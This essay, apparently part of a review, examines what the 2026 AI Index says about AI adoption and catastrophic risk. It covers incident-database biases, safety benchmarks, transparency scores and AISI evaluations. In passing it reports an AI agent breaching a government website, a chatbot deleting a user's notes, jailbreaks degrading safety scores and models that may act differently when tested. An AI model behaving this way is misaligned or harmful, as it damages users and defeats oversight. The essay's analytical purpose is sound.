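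Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations adapt more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. (Bommasani contributed to the AI Index's chapter on responsible AI.) The Index's 2026 edition partly supports their argument. Although 88% of organisations use AI in some form, in nearly every business function fewer than 10% use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Studies find productivity gains of 14 to 26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or negative effects where the work needs more judgement.

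Other figures in the edition fit their view poorly. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, which may be an early effect of AI, though the timing alone does not prove it. Citing the tasks that models failed in the spring edition would not help their argument either, because it does not depend on such failures, which can disappear within months.

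The benchmarks cannot settle one of the main points made by Kapoor and his co-authors, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The tests in the table above all use tasks that can be scored against a fixed standard, so a model could reach 100% on every one without the chasm narrowing. Figures on the use of agents at work are more relevant. If use stayed in single digits for years while models kept improving, that would support their view, and a sudden jump would count against it. But the AI Index's company data came from a survey in June and July 2025, about nine months before the ninth edition appeared, so a jump could be well under way before the AI Index recorded it.

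## Can its statistics inform questions of catastrophic risk?

The AI Index figure that people quote most in arguments about risk is its count of AI incidents, which rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The previous edition reported a 56.4% rise for 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Two such rises in a row sound like a warning, and Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web summary of the ninth edition, gives the two totals without the caveats in the full chapter.

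Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. None of the 362 incidents came close to that. The count could still be useful if small incidents became more common as the danger of a very large one grew. That depends on which incidents get into the database and on whether small and very large harms have the same causes.

### How cases enter the count

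Volunteers send the AI Incident Database reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the editors five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Is there an identifiable AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there real harm, or a credible near miss?
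- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A system counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. The harm has to be more than ordinary inconvenience, but it can be as small as a lawyer having to correct a court filing.

The guide excludes forecasts and failures that stay inside testing. This makes sense for a record of real harms, but it removes much of the evidence that matters most to people worried about catastrophe. If a developer found in its own lab that a model had deceived its testers, or could help someone make a pathogen, the count would not change. The editors also usually leave out dangerous malfunctions that a built-in safeguard stopped.

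Most harms never reach the editors. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all of them from reports in English. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from just 123 named people. If a few of these people had more free time one year, the total could rise noticeably.

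These gaps matter less for the database's original purpose, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes as making similar incidents less likely to happen again. The paper compares the database to the CVE program, a public register of software vulnerabilities. An engineer can learn from a well-documented failure even if nobody knows how common such failures are.

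### Two other ways of counting

The OECD's monitor records many more incidents because software collects them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Stanford HAI reports a six-month average of 326 incidents a month for the monitor and a peak of 435 in January 2026. That average is roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's rate of about 30 a month (362 in a year).

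The higher number may include duplicates, so it isn't simply more complete. The OECD adds articles to an event for up to four days, and acknowledges that its software is likely to treat later articles as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and began relabelling older entries to match, which may have affected the trend.

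Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rely mainly on news reports, probably many of the same ones.

The McKinsey survey doesn't depend on news coverage, and it shows no such rise. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI writes that surveyed organisations reported more incidents, based on a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of affected organisations that had three to five. But the shares with one or two and with ten or more both fell. If each range is counted at its midpoint, and "10+" as ten, affected organisations averaged about 4.1 incidents in 2024 and 4.2 in 2025.

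The survey and the databases can both be accurate. If a criminal uses AI to clone a shop's website, the databases may count an incident that no company in the survey experienced. Managers may also be unaware of some incidents or prefer not to report them. Still, anyone who cites the 55% rise as evidence that AI is going wrong more often inside companies should also mention the 8%.

### Severity, usage and reporting

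The ninth edition describes three of the incidents from 2025. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic language and praise for Adolf Hitler after an update relaxed its safety filters. In China, fraudsters used deepfake videos of the actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him, and some sent money. After the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy, scammers used fake versions of its website to steal customers' money and card details.

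These harms are real, but they have very little in common, and each appears in the text as a single event, however many people it affected. Entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* vary even more. Those for two days in November 2026 include Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which he recovered, and an OpenAI agent breaching an Australian health department website, after which the prime minister announced a new AI regulator. An agent breaking into a government system is much closer to what people mean by loss of control, but each incident adds one to the total.

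A rise in the total can also have several causes. Following the reasoning of Mengesha and colleagues, whose co-authors include McGregor of the AI Incident Database, the count is roughly a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If AI use rose by 55% and nothing else changed, recorded incidents would also rise by 55%, even though AI had become no more dangerous to use.

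Their example of chatbots and self-harm shows how far the incident count and the harm rate can diverge. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. Someone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were getting much worse.

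The estimates are rough, mainly because they apply OpenAI's published rates to every chatbot. Allowing for this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and 10% that both grew. In the remaining 32% of cases, the trend was too unclear to classify. More people still received harmful responses in 2025, so a full account needs the total as well as the rate.

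The OECD partly corrects for media attention by measuring incidents as a share of all AI news. In January 2026, its conference talk *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reported that this share was stable, but by November it had fallen, according to the monitor's page. This correction helps with the "share recorded" part of the product, though the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

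A breakdown by type of harm would be more useful for risk arguments than any total, because a rise in cyberattacks has some bearing on severe risk while a rise in fake shop websites has almost none. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and synthetic media.

### Why counts say little about rare disasters

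Even a perfect count of small incidents would leave the chance of a catastrophe very uncertain. No AI catastrophe has happened in the nine years the AI Index has existed. If the risk were the same every year and the years were independent, the probability of nine years without a catastrophe would be (1 − p)⁹, where p is the yearly risk.

| Assumed yearly risk | Probability of nine years without a catastrophe |
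|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91.4% |
| 10% | 38.7% |
| 28% | 5.2% |

Nine years without a catastrophe barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would now give the lower one a 52% probability. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower risk by ten to one. The record counts against very high risks, but even with a yearly risk of 28%, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of getting through nine years without a catastrophe.

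Assuming constant risk also makes the record seem more informative than it is. The systems of 2017 could do far less than those of 2026, so the early years provide almost no evidence about the danger from current models.

Small incidents could help if their sizes followed a known pattern. Insurers and seismologists estimate the frequency of rare large events partly from common small ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that ten AI incidents a year kill at least one person, and that the number killing at least x people is 10 / x^α. An incident with at least a million deaths would then happen on average once in 100,000 years if α is 1, but once a century if α is 0.5. This modest difference in α changes the estimate a thousandfold, and the AI Index's totals can't be used to estimate α because they contain no information on severity.

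The method also works only if large events have the same causes as small ones. This is roughly true of earthquakes but much less obvious for AI, where neither a romance scam nor an invented legal citation is a small version of an engineered pandemic.

### What developers report about safety

The chapter has little evidence on safety testing because developers report few results. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine benchmarks for responsible AI, its heading for safety, security, fairness, privacy and related properties. They had reported only 5 of the 63 possible results, three for Claude Opus 4.5 and one each for GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large. For capability benchmarks, they had reported 36 of 63.

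An empty cell means the developer published no result on that benchmark. Stanford HAI cautions that companies do carry out internal evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment testing. They rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Not every gap is specific to safety, since Grok 4.1 has no ticks in either table.

Two outside test suites fill part of the gap. HELM Safety combines benchmarks for social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, and resistance to hostile conversations. It also checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and Stanford HAI suspects that the tests can no longer distinguish among the best models.

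AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation, on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". Leading systems generally rate "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use. A separate trial version adds jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Nearly every system scored lower on this version, some by a full grade or more. That result is the most relevant to deliberate misuse, but MLCommons numbered the systems instead of naming them, so readers can't use the chart to compare developers.

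Both suites mainly test how a model responds to harmful requests. A model that could explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but refuses can get the same score as a model that is unable to explain it. The difference matters once someone finds a jailbreak or removes the safeguards from a downloadable model.

The chapter has no measurements of loss of control, of deception by models pursuing their own aims, or of whether models recognise when they are being tested. Its closest data on loss of control come from the McKinsey survey, in which 44% of respondents considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI a relevant risk and 29% said they were actively mitigating it. For biological and cyber capability, the table lists WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, and Cybench, which uses hacking exercises, but it gives no scores for either. Five pages of the chapter cover how well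 models handle languages other than English, which is a reasonable subject for a chapter on responsible AI but shows how different that topic is from catastrophic risk.

### The case for and against using aggregate statistics

Critics can therefore object that such statistics measure the wrong thing for catastrophic risk. An average over ordinary use is a poor guide to what a determined attacker might do, or a future system with both the ability and the opportunity to escape human control. The International AI Safety Report warns that standard tests may miss the contexts most relevant to risk. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, which would make a high safety score falsely reassuring.

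The objection is right about incident totals and refusal scores, but it applies less to some other figures in the AI Index. Many arguments about catastrophe start from claims about the present: that companies are rapidly adding computing power, that a few of them train the leading models, and that outsiders can see little of what they do. The AI Index has figures on each. It also reports that responsible AI papers have stayed at around 8% of accepted papers at the main general AI conferences since 2019, which bears on the common claim that safety research is failing to catch up.

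The main evidence on disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their training data, computing power and models, and about the models' effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI concludes that AI companies became less transparent.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used a new set of indicators, so the two averages come from different sets of questions. Seven companies prepared their own reports in 2025, but the Index team wrote the other six and may have missed things that those companies would have disclosed. The 2025 scores are better evidence than the change. IBM scored 95, but Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The low scores support the claim that outsiders cannot check much of what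 the developers of the most capable models do.

Stanford HAI also acknowledges that persistent gaps in measurement limit the whole discussion of responsible AI. The nearly empty benchmark table is useful evidence of one such gap.

The conditions that the AI Index describes don't by themselves give a probability of catastrophe. Two people could accept every number in it, yet one might put the risk this century at 0.1% and the other at 20%. They probably disagree about whether very capable systems would pursue goals that people didn't intend, whether safeguards would hold, and how much AI would help someone trying to build a weapon. Settling any of these questions takes tests aimed at them.

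### Tests aimed at severe risks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs tests of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together results from evaluations of leading models since November 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the evaluations cover cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The AI Index's chapter has no measurements for several of these subjects.

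AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In 2026 it reported that this length had been doubling every few months in its narrow set of tasks, and that the doubling had become faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. A forecaster can use these results directly to estimate how soon an unskilled attacker could do serious damage. The incident count would reflect the same change only after someone had carried out an attack and a newspaper had reported it.

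AISI's results still measure what a model can do in a test, and the chance of a disaster also depends on who wants to cause one and how well the targets defend themselves. Data on real attacks would help in estimating those factors, but real attacks are hard to count. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to AI-assisted cyberattacks, they could not classify the trend, partly because attackers hide and failed attacks go unreported.

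Mandatory reporting could eventually produce better data. California requires the largest developers to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and New York will do so from 2027. These reports would bear much more directly on catastrophic risk than anything in the AI Incident Database. But neither law requires anyone to publish them, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so the AI Index may not be able to include them.
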